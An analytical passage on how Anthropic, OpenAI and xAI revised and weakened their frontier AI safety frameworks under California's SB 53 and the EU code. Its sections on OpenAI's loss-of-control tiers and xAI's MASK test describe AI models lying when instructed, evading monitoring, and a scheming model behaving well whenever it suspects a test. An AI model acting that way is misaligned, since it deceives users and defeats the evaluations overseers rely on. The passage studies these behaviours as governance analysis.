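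Achievable goals can also be easy ones. By 2 April 2026, less than six weeks after version 3.0 took effect, Anthropic had met two of its goals by starting its "moonshot" research projects on security and finishing an internal report on how changes to its data retention policies could improve its safeguards. It then replaced the research goal with more detailed ones. Starting a project is much easier than making it succeed, so this early progress is weak evidence of how ambitious the other goals are. To judge that, outsiders would need to know what Anthropic expected to do anyway, as with the sector targets in Britain's Climate Change Agreements.

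Anthropic must publish a Risk Report every three to six months explaining how dangerous it thinks its models are and whether their benefits justify the risk. The reports also cover some models that it uses only internally. If Anthropic goes ahead largely because other developers pose similar risks, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the report. In that case, Anthropic must also explain how its safeguards compare with competitors' and what it has done to encourage regulation. This keeps part of METR's proposed escape clause, since the company has to admit to serious risks in public, but it can then continue without invoking an exception.

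### Changes since February 2026

None of the four later versions has restored the promise to pause or weakened the policy to a similar degree. Version 3.1 clarified that Anthropic may pause whenever it thinks this is right, which it could already do. Version 3.2 slightly increased outside control by letting the Long-Term Benefit Trust request an external review of a Risk Report and requiring the Trust to approve the reviewers.

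Version 3.3 made the threshold for new kinds of weapons stricter in one way and looser in another. It now includes weapons that could do about as much damage as COVID-19, whereas version 3.0 covered only weapons that could do far more. But a model now meets the threshold only if it can stand in for one of a small number of world-leading specialists. Before, it only had to give an expert-backed team significant help.

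The changes to the threshold for automated research matter more, because crossing it can make external review compulsory. In version 3.4, a model crosses it if it could replace Anthropic's entire research staff at a competitive cost. The threshold is also met if AI progress reaches twice its earlier rate for reasons that plausibly include automation, and the trend looks likely to accelerate further. If AI tools doubled the pace of research while a chip shortage halved it, overall progress would stay the same and this second test would not be met. Anthropic argues that the threshold should capture the start of runaway improvement, which would not be happening in this case. But AI could still be doing a great deal of the research before the second test was met.

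Version 3.4 also guarantees fully unredacted Risk Reports to at least 200 employees, rather than to all staff with ordinary clearance. Anthropic cites its growth and the need to protect sensitive information. The company relies on employees to object if the public version leaves out too much, so the change slightly weakens an internal check, though many employees can still object.

The board must approve any change to the policy and must consult the trust, and Anthropic has to publish the new text by the day it takes effect. Anthropic doesn't have to wait for outsiders to comment, and they can't block a weaker version.

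### Karnofsky's explanation

On the day Anthropic released version 3.0, Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on it, published a long personal explanation that gave the most direct account of why the first policy was so strict. Karnofsky had worked with METR on the idea of such policies in 2023, joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 and began pushing for the rewrite a month later.

Karnofsky had always regarded the 2023 policy as a first attempt that Anthropic would revise. The METR proposals started from what would make AI safe, not from what companies could achieve. He assumed that the companies knew better what was feasible and would object to anything that was not. Some aims looked out of reach even then, such as protecting models from theft by a state if very powerful AI arrived soon. But he thought it useful to agree that they were desirable and work out the details later.

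Karnofsky did not expect people to treat these policies as hard commitments that would be very difficult to revise. But many critics came to see any move towards weaker commitments as dishonourable in itself. If he had seen future changes that way, the initial design would have been "far less ambitious".

This is close to a direct statement of the hedging explanation. In the simple model, a party promises 88 if it expects weakening to be easy (k = 1.25) and 52 if it expects weakening to be hard (k = 5). If it promises 88 and then finds that k is 5, its expected payoff is −8 instead of the 64 it had counted on. Anthropic's formal rules allowed it to loosen the policy at any time, but Karnofsky describes a year of slow and difficult work to do it. Public expectations and internal resistance had made the policy harder to weaken than the people who wrote it had foreseen.

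The statement is limited evidence. Karnofsky wrote it in retrospect to defend a change he had led, and it is easier to say in 2026 that a strict policy was a mistake than it would have been in 2023. He was also not yet working full-time at Anthropic when it adopted the first version, so the remark is evidence only of what one influential adviser would have recommended. The company might have chosen a strict text anyway, for example to impress customers, recruits or politicians.

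Karnofsky's advice for the future is more cautious. The new policy makes fewer commitments whose consequences Anthropic does not understand well, and a later version may tighten them if the old problems seem to have gone. In the two-period version of the simple model, a party also starts with a weaker promise that it may tighten later, when tightening is easier than loosening.

### External review

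On external review, Anthropic knowingly pledged less than it intended to do, and the evidence for this does not depend on anyone's memory of 2023. Version 3.0 requires the company to submit a Risk Report to outside experts only if a model has crossed the threshold for automated research and the public version is so heavily redacted that readers could not properly judge its conclusions. Yet Karnofsky wrote that Anthropic wanted regular external reviews as soon as possible and had already started one of its first report.

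Karnofsky's main reason for committing to external review only at a high threshold was uncertainty about finding a suitable reviewer. A reviewer would see highly sensitive information and could criticise Anthropic in public, and the company could not easily reply without revealing secrets. Few organisations were qualified, and some had conflicts of interest, since many Anthropic employees have friends at AI safety charities and might donate to them. The high threshold reduced the chance that Anthropic would find no suitable reviewer and regret the promise.

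Hedging was only one reason. Karnofsky admits that the threshold should ideally have been lower, and that the company had not found time to refine it. The company also wanted its commitment to future reviews to encourage potential reviewers to prepare.

Little had come of this intention by the summer. A panel that assessed evidence up to 3 June 2026 for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found almost no genuinely independent review at any AI company. One panellist wrote that Anthropic had "no independent audit and minimal external footprint".

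Version 3.4, which took effect in July, required external review only in the same narrow circumstances as before or at the trust's request. Anthropic had said it meant to do more, but there would be an overhang only once it regularly carried out full reviews.

If Anthropic was hedging, it should write regular reviews into the policy once it has found that they work. Outside pressure could lead to the same result. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #83* that Anthropic and five other companies signed a White House accord of voluntary safety commitments in September 2026. In December, Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that AI companies including Anthropic had agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the month. If Anthropic's policy became stricter after these agreements, that would be weaker evidence that the company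 had been waiting to learn from experience.

### Competition and distorted risk assessment

Anthropic's official explanation for version 3.0 is competition. It argues that if it paused while less careful developers continued, they would set the pace and it would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) adds that governments had been slow to act and that it could probably not meet the highest safety levels alone. It cites a RAND report that calls Level 5 security "currently not possible". But the requirement that Anthropic turned into a recommendation was roughly Level 4, so the quotation does not show whether Anthropic could have met it. Karnofsky's claim is more relevant. He says that Anthropic might need to protect its models against states within about two years, and that it could not have done so in that time without a pause or something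 close to one.

The company is like the students in the public goods experiments, who gave little at first because they feared others would not follow. But Karnofsky disagrees with part of the official explanation and does not see the race to build powerful AI as a coordination problem. Some competitors would treat a pause at Anthropic as an opportunity, and Karnofsky doubts they would have joined one even if everyone else had. If so, a voluntary minimum for the industry would not help much, because one unwilling company could keep it low, as single players did in the experiments.

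Karnofsky also says that the prospect of weak regulation was not new, and that the rewrite was mainly meant to correct flaws in the policy's design. The most serious flaw was its effect on risk assessment. If Anthropic decided that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, it might have to stop development, which would do the company great harm. This put staff under pressure to conclude that the model had not crossed the threshold or that the safeguards were good enough. Karnofsky felt this pressure, but does not think the staff made unreasonable decisions.

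The simple model leaves out this problem because it assumes everyone can see when a party falls short. Here, Anthropic itself decided whether its promise applied. A heavier penalty gives a company more reason to promise less, but also more reason to interpret the evidence in its own favour. Companies with emissions targets for 2020 faced a similar temptation, and many let a target disappear instead of reporting failure.

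The evidence on biological weapons risk was ambiguous. Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests, so the company could no longer show that the risk was low, but passing did not show that the risk was high. More capable models were available before longer laboratory studies ended. Anthropic applied ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution in 2025. It could do so because the safeguards were feasible, but a precautionary pause would have been far more expensive.

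The simple model also leaves out that a strict promise can improve what a company does. Karnofsky credits the old policy with much of Anthropic's progress on filters that stop people from using its models to make weapons. The work involved many departments with other priorities, and it helped that everyone knew the company had publicly committed to it. The undefined requirements of ASL-4 didn't help in this way, because they seemed too distant for staff to plan towards. A moderately ambitious promise may therefore be worth making even if the company is not sure it can keep it.

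### Critics of the change

Some of Anthropic's critics think it went back on its word. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who served on the Future of Life Institute panel, said AI companies now plan to release new systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". This overstates Anthropic's position, since the company says it would still strongly consider a pause and has to justify its decisions publicly. But Russell is right that the new policy allows Anthropic to release a model whose risks it considers high, provided it believes the benefits are greater.

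Williams and Freund were also critical at first. They worried that Anthropic would now be more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, because breaking an explicit promise to pause would have caused a scandal. A Risk Report that describes high risks and justifies a release will probably attract less attention. They eventually took a more favourable view, partly because they had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, and partly because they prefer an honest statement of its limits to a promise it would not keep.

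If most readers shared their doubts, Anthropic gained little by making the promise and lost little by withdrawing it. But others had clearly believed it, since Williams and Freund report that some people lost trust in the company's commitments and now have less reason to believe the new ones. That reduces the benefit of making promises for Anthropic, and perhaps for other developers.

They also point out that Anthropic could have added commitments it could easily have kept, such as a minimum number of safety staff or board approval for its most capable models. If it had only wanted to replace unrealistic promises with realistic ones, it would have had good reason to add these. Their absence fits Karnofsky's more cautious approach, though it could equally mean that nobody pressed for them.

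### Whether other developers also started strict

Seven experts who graded nine AI developers for the Future of Life Institute's index concluded that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, like Anthropic, had weakened or abandoned earlier pledges to pause if their systems approached certain danger levels. WBUR reported the findings in July 2026 in *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds*.

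The Future of Life Institute's index gives the most detail on Anthropic, but it also covers other companies. One reviewer noted that OpenAI's framework now lets it adjust its requirements in response to what competitors do. According to the index, Google DeepMind has effectively cancelled the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework, and Meta has retreated from its own. Some of these companies added to their frameworks at the same time. Google DeepMind's, for example, now covers manipulation by AI and models used only inside the company.

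The developers made a strong promise early and weakened it as it became more likely to matter, the reverse of what we would see if they had hedged from the start. This fits the simple model when k is low. No law stopped them from revising their frameworks, and they could expect some goodwill in the meantime.

But the four companies are not independent tests. Many developers modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's, so they may have copied its promise to pause without working out what they would lose by keeping it. They may also have followed one another in retreating from it. One reviewer blamed Anthropic for having "undermined safety frameworks across the board", but the index does not show that Anthropic's decision caused the others.

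The panel's views also call for some caution. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) points out that the Future of Life Institute has long campaigned for strong action on catastrophic risks, and that several panellists share its concerns. This matters more for the grades than for the finding about pauses, which anyone can check against the published texts. For Anthropic, the finding agrees with the company's own account and with the analysis by Williams and Freund.

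Despite its criticism, the panel gave Anthropic's safety framework a B−, the highest grade among the nine companies. Four others (DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral) had not published a framework. A developer that fears being held to its promises can avoid writing any, as websites once could with privacy policies. But a company may just as easily publish nothing because it sees no benefit in a framework, so the four missing frameworks are no better evidence of hedging than a high tariff ceiling that nobody asked a government to lower.

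## Separate legal documents at Anthropic and OpenAI under California's SB 53

Since 1 January 2026, SB 53 has required the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework. The law applies in full to companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. Their frameworks must address catastrophic risks, for which the threshold is more than 50 people killed or seriously injured in one incident, or more than $1 billion in damage. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI legislation, reproduces the law's text.

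### What the law requires

A company must describe how it approaches ten subjects, including the thresholds it uses to recognise dangerous capabilities, the safeguards it applies, how it reviews those safeguards before a release, how it uses outside assessors and how it protects unreleased model weights. The law doesn't set the thresholds or specify how strong the safeguards must be. A company could apparently meet the requirement on outside assessors by writing that it may consult some when it sees fit.

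The company then has to follow what it wrote. A violation can bring a civil penalty of up to $1 million, depending on its severity, and only California's Attorney General can sue. For the smallest company covered, $1 million is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue, so bad publicity is probably a bigger worry than a single fine. The law also protects employees responsible for managing these risks if they report a violation, which makes hiding a breach riskier.

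The rules on changing a framework are much looser. A company must review its framework every year and, if it makes a material change, publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. The law does not forbid weakening a framework or require an official to approve the change. It also has no equivalent of the Gateway rule in privacy enforcement, which holds a company to its old promise for data it collected under that promise.

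Suppose a developer has promised independent tests of every new model, then learns that the tests for its next one will take three months. Releasing the model without them would break the law, but the developer could probably do so legally if it first deleted the promise and then published its reasons on time. Because it has 30 days to publish the change, it may even be able to release the model before the public sees the new text. However, the report it must publish with each new model has to summarise the steps it took to fulfil its framework, so the change would be hard to hide for long.

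A company that foresees a breach can therefore avoid the penalty by revising its framework first, so k in the simple model is then no larger than the trouble of revising. The company needs slack mainly for breaches it does not foresee, including those that arise because someone else interprets its text differently.

SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about whether a company is following its framework, except for statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. This exception does not cover the duty to follow the framework, so a company that honestly misreads its own framework could still be in breach. That gives companies a reason to include few precise duties in their frameworks.

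The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice adds tighter procedures for companies that sign it. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) explains that signatories must attach a changelog to each update, stating how and why the framework changed, and send the update to the EU's AI Office within five business days. A company can still weaken its framework under these rules, but it has to explain the change.

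Anthropic, which supported SB 53, said when it announced its compliance framework in December 2025 that the law "ensures these commitments can't be abandoned quietly". Zhu's research casts some doubt on that claim. Zhu traced individual commitments through twelve revisions of safety frameworks by seven developers, and checked whether a reader could learn what had changed from each company's own account of the revision.

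| | Revisions before 2026 | Revisions since January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Changes to existing commitments that weakened, removed or relocated them | 78% | 72% |
| All changes that the company's account did not clearly identify | 60% | 67% |

The second row covers only eight revisions, because xAI published no account of any of its four. Language models did much of the coding, and no one else coded the changes independently of Zhu. A change that loosens a commitment in one way and tightens it in another also counts as a weakening. The small differences between the columns therefore mean little, but they give no sign that SB 53 has worked as a no-weakening rule in its first months.

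### Anthropic's compliance framework

Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework on 19 December 2025, two weeks before SB 53 took effect. The company said it would use this document to comply with SB 53 and other regulations, while its Responsible Scaling Policy would remain voluntary and describe best practice "even when that goes beyond or otherwise differs from current regulatory requirements".

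The thresholds in the enforceable document cover more risks than those in the voluntary policy. According to Anthropic's Transparency Hub, a web page on its voluntary commitments, the compliance framework covers cyberattacks, manipulation, sabotage and loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. The voluntary policy's thresholds cover only chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and automated research. Regulation is the most likely reason for the extra subjects, since they match the risks that companies must assess under the EU code.

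Anthropic has kept the thresholds in its voluntary policy and its compliance framework similar where the two documents overlap. Each time it substantially changed the thresholds in the policy, it also changed the framework.

| New version of the voluntary policy | Next version of the compliance framework | Days between them | Main changes to the compliance framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0, 24 February 2026 | 1.1, 2 March | 6 | Revised risk tiers in all four categories; early tiers for manipulation |
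| 3.3, 26 May 2026 | 1.2, 8 June | 13 | Revised thresholds for automated research and new weapons |
| 3.4, 8 July 2026 | 2, 24 July | 16 | Automated research threshold aligned with the voluntary policy |

Anthropic's legal text has followed its voluntary one, apparently even when the voluntary one became looser in some respects. We would not expect this if Anthropic had written a loose legal text to protect itself and kept its real standards elsewhere. Anthropic also revised the legal text three times in just over seven months, which shows how easily a company can change an enforceable framework.

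Outsiders cannot check whether those revisions made the framework stricter or looser. Zhu found that Anthropic had removed the three earlier versions from the website where it publishes the document. The changelog remains, but its entries often give the purpose of a change, such as making a threshold "better track the threat model of concern", without indicating whether the change tightened or loosened the framework.

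Anthropic now promises more about security audits in its enforceable compliance framework than in its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy. Until February 2026, the policy committed Anthropic to developing plans for auditing its security programme. Anthropic expected these audits to include independent checks of its risk assessments, sampling of its security controls and tests by well-known experts. Version 3.0 of the policy dropped this passage. The current compliance framework states that security controls are "regularly tested and independently reviewed", which is less detailed but describes an existing practice rather than a plan. Zhu notes that Anthropic's announcement of version 3.0 did not connect the two passages. Anthropic's promise not to weaken its ASL-3 protections remains in the voluntary policy.

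SB 53 requires Anthropic to describe its approach to releases and outside review but sets no minimum for either. Anthropic's voluntary policy makes more specific promises. It requires regular Risk Reports, but requires external review only in narrow circumstances. The Transparency Hub describes the same reports as "subject to review by independent external parties", which a reader could easily take to mean all of them. The ban on misleading statements extends beyond the compliance framework, so a company has to be careful about such summaries too.

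### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI had no separate legal document when SB 53 took effect. Its safety framework was the Preparedness Framework, which it first published in December 2023 and replaced with a second version in April 2025. The second version defines two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical, and links each to safeguards.

In early February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said it was the first to reach the High level for cybersecurity. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, then accused OpenAI of breaking both its own Preparedness Framework and the new law. The group pointed out that when a model poses a high cybersecurity risk, the framework calls for special safeguards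 to prevent it from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. It said OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place.

OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if a model combined high cyber risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown such autonomy. The company admitted that the wording of its framework was "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify it in the safety report published with the model. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and did not find them ambiguous.

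The parties also disagreed about how autonomous the model was. OpenAI said it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy, so it relied on substitute tests and its own experts' judgement. The Midas Project replied that an earlier, less capable OpenAI model had already led the world on benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. So even under OpenAI's reading of the rule, its compliance depended on a judgement that outsiders could not check.

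The timing of the clarification is the weakest part of OpenAI's defence. SB 53 would have required the company to publish a modified framework with a justification if it had changed the rule, but not if it had only explained what the rule always meant. A company accused of a breach will naturally prefer to say it was only explaining, and an unclear text makes that claim easier to defend. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have settled the question before the release.

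The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but would not confirm or deny any investigation. Without a ruling, other developers could not learn from the case how a court would interpret an unclear framework.

They could still learn something about drafting. The Midas Project had a case because OpenAI had tied a particular safeguard to a particular test result, and had itself announced that result. If OpenAI had promised only "appropriate safeguards", the group's case would have been much weaker.

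Suppose a developer plans ten releases under its framework, and each public dispute costs it $3 million in penalties, legal fees and lost business. A precise rule that leads to disputes over one release in five would cost $6 million on average, while a vague rule that leads to disputes over one in fifty would cost $0.6 million. The developer will keep the precise rule only if it is worth at least $5.4 million more in trust, recruitment or better work inside the company.

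Clear drafting would also have protected OpenAI. It could have written that the safeguards apply only to models with both capabilities, and the Midas Project would then have had to argue only about autonomy. But that rule is clear because it covers fewer models, and a company that responds to such a dispute with either vaguer or narrower wording promises less. The company could instead keep the strict reading and install the safeguards, but neither the fine nor the publicity makes that the least burdensome choice.

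California's Attorney General could limit this temptation by looking beyond the literal text of safety frameworks, as the FTC does with privacy policies. But Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, thinks the law asks for very little, summarizing it as "just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it.

### OpenAI's second document

On 28 May 2026, less than four months after the dispute began, OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, in which it designates the document as its framework under SB 53. In the announcement, OpenAI (2026) said that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach and includes practices beyond what the law requires.

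In Europe, the new document also serves as the public summary of a fuller framework under the EU code, so some of OpenAI's commitments there may not be public.

| Point | Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | Frontier Governance Framework (May 2026) | What OpenAI promises in the enforceable text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | High and Critical levels for weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement | Nearly the same definitions for weapons and cyberattacks; adds manipulation and wider loss of control | About the same, for more risks |
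| Conditions for release | Safeguards required at the High level, with an exception related to competitors | No release if the remaining risk is above "acceptable" levels | Less that outsiders can check, but no exception |
| Security | Stronger controls for more capable models | A list of current practices for all covered models | More detail, but no promise to do more as capabilities grow |
| Outside review | At OpenAI's discretion | At OpenAI's discretion | The same |

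OpenAI's middle tier for biological and chemical weapons, for example, applies to a model that gives people with only basic training meaningful help that enables them to create known threats. The tiers for the added risks are less settled. OpenAI sets none for manipulation, which it thinks it can better address by monitoring models after release, and it calls most of the loss-of-control tiers exploratory. A model seems to reach the middle loss-of-control tier only if it can both do an expert's sustained work and reliably evade monitoring, so a model that could do only the work might remain in the lowest tier.

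The larger difference is in what happens when a model reaches a tier. The Preparedness Framework requires OpenAI to have strong enough safeguards before it releases a model rated High, and also during development if the model is rated Critical. The enforceable text doesn't tie any tier to a particular safeguard. OpenAI weighs the tier along with other evidence, decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and releases the model only with further safeguards if it is not. Critics of another release like GPT-5.3-Codex would therefore have to show that the risk was unacceptable, which is much harder than showing that a safeguard was missing.

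The enforceable text has no equivalent of the Preparedness Framework's clause on competitors, which lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment and keep its own safeguards more protective than the competitor's. The clause is a conditional escape clause, like the one in Anthropic's earlier policy.

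Leaving out the exception for competitors may make little practical difference, although the promise looks stricter without it. A company needs such an exception if it has promised a specific safeguard that it may later want to drop. If it has instead promised an acceptable level of risk, and decides for itself what is acceptable, it can take competitors into account without an exception. It can also amend the text.

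On security, OpenAI lists encryption of model weights, multi-person approval for access, staff screening, penetration testing and outside certification. An official could check most of these, so this part of the document is more concrete than the part on releases. OpenAI already follows these practices, so promising them carries little risk, as with Anthropic's ASL-3 protections.

On outside review, OpenAI writes that it "may solicit and obtain input from external experts". SB 53 did not cause this weak promise. In the first version of the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI had committed to keep giving outside researchers and governments access to its models for testing. Zhu found that the April 2025 version left only a discretionary clause, and that none of the twelve items in its changelog mentioned the change. California enacted SB 53 five months later.

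Zhu traced 32 changes to existing commitments in the same revision, and 30 of them weakened or removed a commitment. Comparing OpenAI's enforceable text with only the 2025 version therefore understates how far the company had moved from its original promises. Most of that movement came while the framework was still entirely voluntary.

The two texts also differ in which models they cover. The enforceable text's coverage depends on the law's computing-power thresholds and in some cases includes models used only inside the company. OpenAI says its voluntary Preparedness Framework does not depend on such thresholds. A dangerous model that took relatively little computing power to train could therefore be covered by the voluntary text but not the enforceable one.

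SB 53 may still cover the Preparedness Framework. The law defines a framework as a company's documented protocols for assessing, managing and mitigating catastrophic risks, and the older document fits that definition too. OpenAI also writes that the two documents "together describe OpenAI's practices", and refers readers to the older one for details of how it decides on releases. The Attorney General could argue that OpenAI must follow both, or that claiming to follow the voluntary one while ignoring it is misleading. But either case would be harder to make than one based on the document OpenAI has named.

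### Hedging and legal tidiness

Companies have ordinary reasons to write a separate document for regulators. California's law and the EU code have different requirements, and neither set matches the subjects that the companies' own safety researchers chose. OpenAI has to state that one of its companies is responsible for compliance in the United States and another in Europe, which would be out of place in a research document. A separate document also lets safety staff revise their own framework without checking every sentence against a statute.

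SB 53 does not require two documents, however. Zhu's collection covers twelve developers and includes separate compliance frameworks only from Anthropic and OpenAI. Microsoft, which adapted a single framework to the law, used to promise a discussion every six months about how that framework might need to improve. In February 2026 it changed this to at least every twelve months, saying it was aligning the schedule with "regulatory obligations". SB 53 requires a review once a year. Having two documents may therefore protect ambitious promises, because lawyers have less reason to cut them from the one that is not enforceable.

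The simple model shows why a company might want both an enforceable text and a voluntary one. In the earlier example, the best promise was 52 in an enforceable text (k = 5) and 88 in a voluntary one (k = 1.25). If every public promise were enforceable, the company would publish only the 52. With two texts, it can earn goodwill with the higher figure while being legally bound only to the lower one. The public gets a modest promise that the company will probably keep and an ambitious one that will probably prove too strict. A voluntary promise can still help if it leads staff to do more, as Karnofsky says Anthropic's did, but the two texts do not deserve equal weight.

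OpenAI says its practices go beyond what the law requires, so by its own account it promises less in the enforceable text than it does in practice. Anthropic says only that its voluntary policy may go beyond the law or differ from it. Neither statement explains why a company would hold back. Companies are unlikely to fear being unable to weaken the text later, since SB 53 leaves them free to do so and Anthropic revised its own so often. They more plausibly fear an accidental or disputed breach. They also have little to gain from promising more than they must in a document the law requires them to publish.

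The evidence of hedging is stronger for OpenAI than for Anthropic. OpenAI kept its thresholds but no longer tied each one to a specific safeguard, the feature that had got it into trouble in February. It may have planned the document before then, though, because European requirements were also approaching. Anthropic wrote its compliance framework before anyone had accused a company of breaking the law, covered more risks in it than in its voluntary policy, and kept the thresholds that appear in both documents aligned. Legal tidiness explains most of what is visible in Anthropic's case. Anthropic clearly values the freedom to change its mind, but it has asked for that freedom openly by arguing for federal rules that avoid locking in specific technical approaches.

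Longer documents have not produced firm commitments. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that five developers, including Anthropic and OpenAI, had published fuller frameworks as compliance deadlines approached. But it judged the frameworks to have "weak teeth" because they sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or a clear statement of who decides.

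OpenAI's later changes offer a better test of its motives. In August 2026 Axios reported that the company would rewrite its safety rules, replacing the approach in the Preparedness Framework. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, OpenAI described a system based on safety cases, which are evidence-based arguments that a model is safe enough. The company now requires a review before a model moves from research to staff use, and another before release.

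OpenAI has promised in its enforceable document to keep the document up to date with its policies and to assess it at least every twelve months from the date SB 53 took effect, so the first assessment is due by the start of January 2027. If OpenAI makes the new reviews routine but still leaves them out of the enforceable document, hedging will be the more likely explanation, because a company that was only keeping its legal paperwork separate would have little reason to omit them.

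## xAI's numerical safety thresholds, 2025 to 2026

In August 2025 xAI, the Elon Musk company that develops the Grok models, published two numerical safety limits for its models. Anthropic and OpenAI mostly rely on their own judgment to decide whether a model is safe enough to release. xAI also publishes its models' test scores, so outsiders can compare them with the limits, much as they can compare a tariff with its ceiling.

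| Text | Limit on dishonesty in the MASK test | Limit on answering restricted biology and chemistry queries | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | "X%", for example 50% | None | Draft |
| August 2025 | Less than 1 in 2 | Less than 1 in 20 | Voluntary |
| December 2025 | Less than 1 in 2 | Less than 1 in 20 | Written to comply with SB 53 |
| June 2026 | None | None | Refers to the EU code |

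### From the draft to the first limits

In its draft, xAI wrote each threshold as a letter, with a suggested value in brackets. The draft covered only models that the company had not begun developing. xAI promised an update within three months but took about six. Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, noted that the company launched its next major model in July without the industry-standard safety report.

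The missing report, xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), is dated 20 August, the same day as the finished framework. xAI therefore probably knew how Grok 4 had scored when it set its final limits. The table covers the six tests that have both an example limit in the draft and a score in the Grok 4 report.

| Test | Example limit in the draft (%) | Grok 4's score (%) | Limit in the August framework |
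|---|---|---|---|
| MASK (dishonesty) | 50 | 43 | 50% |
| VCT (solving problems in virology experiments) | 15 | 60 | None |
| WMDP-Bio (hazardous biological knowledge) | 65 | 87 | None |
| BioLP-bench (finding mistakes in laboratory protocols) | 20 | 47 | None |
| WMDP-Cyber (hazardous knowledge of hacking) | 50 | 79 | None |
| Cybench (hacking exercises) | 30 | 43 | None |

xAI kept the one example limit that Grok 4 met and dropped the five that it exceeded. This looks worse than it probably was. The draft may have meant scores with safeguards switched on, whereas xAI switched them off to measure Grok 4's knowledge and hacking skills. Some of the examples were also unrealistic as limits on what a model knows, since GPT-4 already scored 82 per cent on WMDP-Bio. xAI (2025) replaced the biology limits with one on how often a model answers restricted queries, which makes sense if the danger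 lies in what the model tells people. But it set no limit for hacking, and the only limit it carried over required nothing new of its main model. Downs and colleagues would call that a shallow commitment.

The August text also had an escape clause, in which xAI wrote that the benefits of a release might outweigh the risks identified by a particular benchmark. Unlike METR's proposed clause for cautious developers, it did not require the company to tell anyone when it relied on the clause. The draft had contained the same clause, but also a sentence, which xAI later dropped, calling safeguards adequate "only if" the model's scores were within the thresholds.

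### What MASK measures

For MASK (Model Alignment between Statements and Knowledge), xAI uses a set of 1,000 questions. The tester first puts the model in a situation where lying would be useful and records its answer, then asks about the same fact in a neutral setting to find out what the model believes. The model has lied if its beliefs are consistent and its first answer explicitly contradicts them.

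In one question, the model plays a marketing assistant at San Diego Zoo in 2022, and a tourist asks whether the zoo has living woolly mammoths. If the model answers yes to the tourist but no in the neutral setting, its answer to the tourist counts as a lie. Refusals and evasive answers do not count as lies, so a model with a dishonesty rate of 43 per cent may have answered truthfully in far fewer than 57 per cent of cases.

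xAI used the test to assess the risk of losing control of a model, on the grounds that a tendency to deceive makes this more likely. AI Lab Watch's *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* replied that MASK has "almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment". People who worry about loss of control mainly fear that an AI will pursue aims of its own and hide them. In MASK, the model usually lies because its instructions push it towards a false answer. An obedient model with no aims of its own can fail, and a scheming one can pass by behaving well whenever it suspects a test. xAI conceded in its framework that a model may change its behaviour if it recognises a test. The critic also thought that 50 per cent was far too high even if the test had been relevant.

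xAI's own results support the main criticism. In xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025), the company reports that adding a few lines telling the model to be truthful cut its dishonesty rate from 47 to 21 per cent. It is hard to believe that such a small change more than halved the risk of losing control of the model. The score says more about how easily a customer could use a model to mislead people. That is worth limiting too, but it is a different risk.

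### The scores of xAI's models

| Model | Date of report | Dishonesty rate on MASK (%) | Below 50%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 20 August 2025 | 43 | Yes |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | 26 August 2025 | 71.9 | No |
| Grok 4 Fast, with reasoning | 19 September 2025 | 47 | Yes |
| Grok 4 Fast, without reasoning | 19 September 2025 | 63 | No |
| Grok 4.1, with reasoning | 17 November 2025 | 49 | Yes |
| Grok 4.1, without reasoning | 17 November 2025 | 46 | Yes |
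| Grok 4.20 | 7 April 2026 | 27 (modified test) | Yes |

Within days of adopting the limit, xAI announced the first model to exceed it. Grok Code Fast 1 is a coding agent that can read and edit files and run commands by itself. xAI wrote that it had quietly released the model the week before under the codename "sonic", so developers were probably using it at about the time the company adopted the limit.

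xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025) does not mention the limit. The company suggested that its safety training might have raised the score, because it taught the model to answer every query that showed no clear intent to do something prohibited. xAI said the result raised no serious concerns because the model was for coding and few people would use it as a general assistant. It also rated the overall risk as low because the model was less capable than Grok 4 in areas such as virology and hacking.

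The argument from capability is more convincing than the argument from intended use, since a weaker model can do less damage. xAI acknowledged in the same document that people could use the model for general chat, and a coding agent that misleads its user can also do harm. But the framework made no exception for weak models or for coding. xAI could have invoked its clause about benefits outweighing risks, but did not. On a plain reading, xAI released a model that failed the company's own test for release by almost 22 percentage points.

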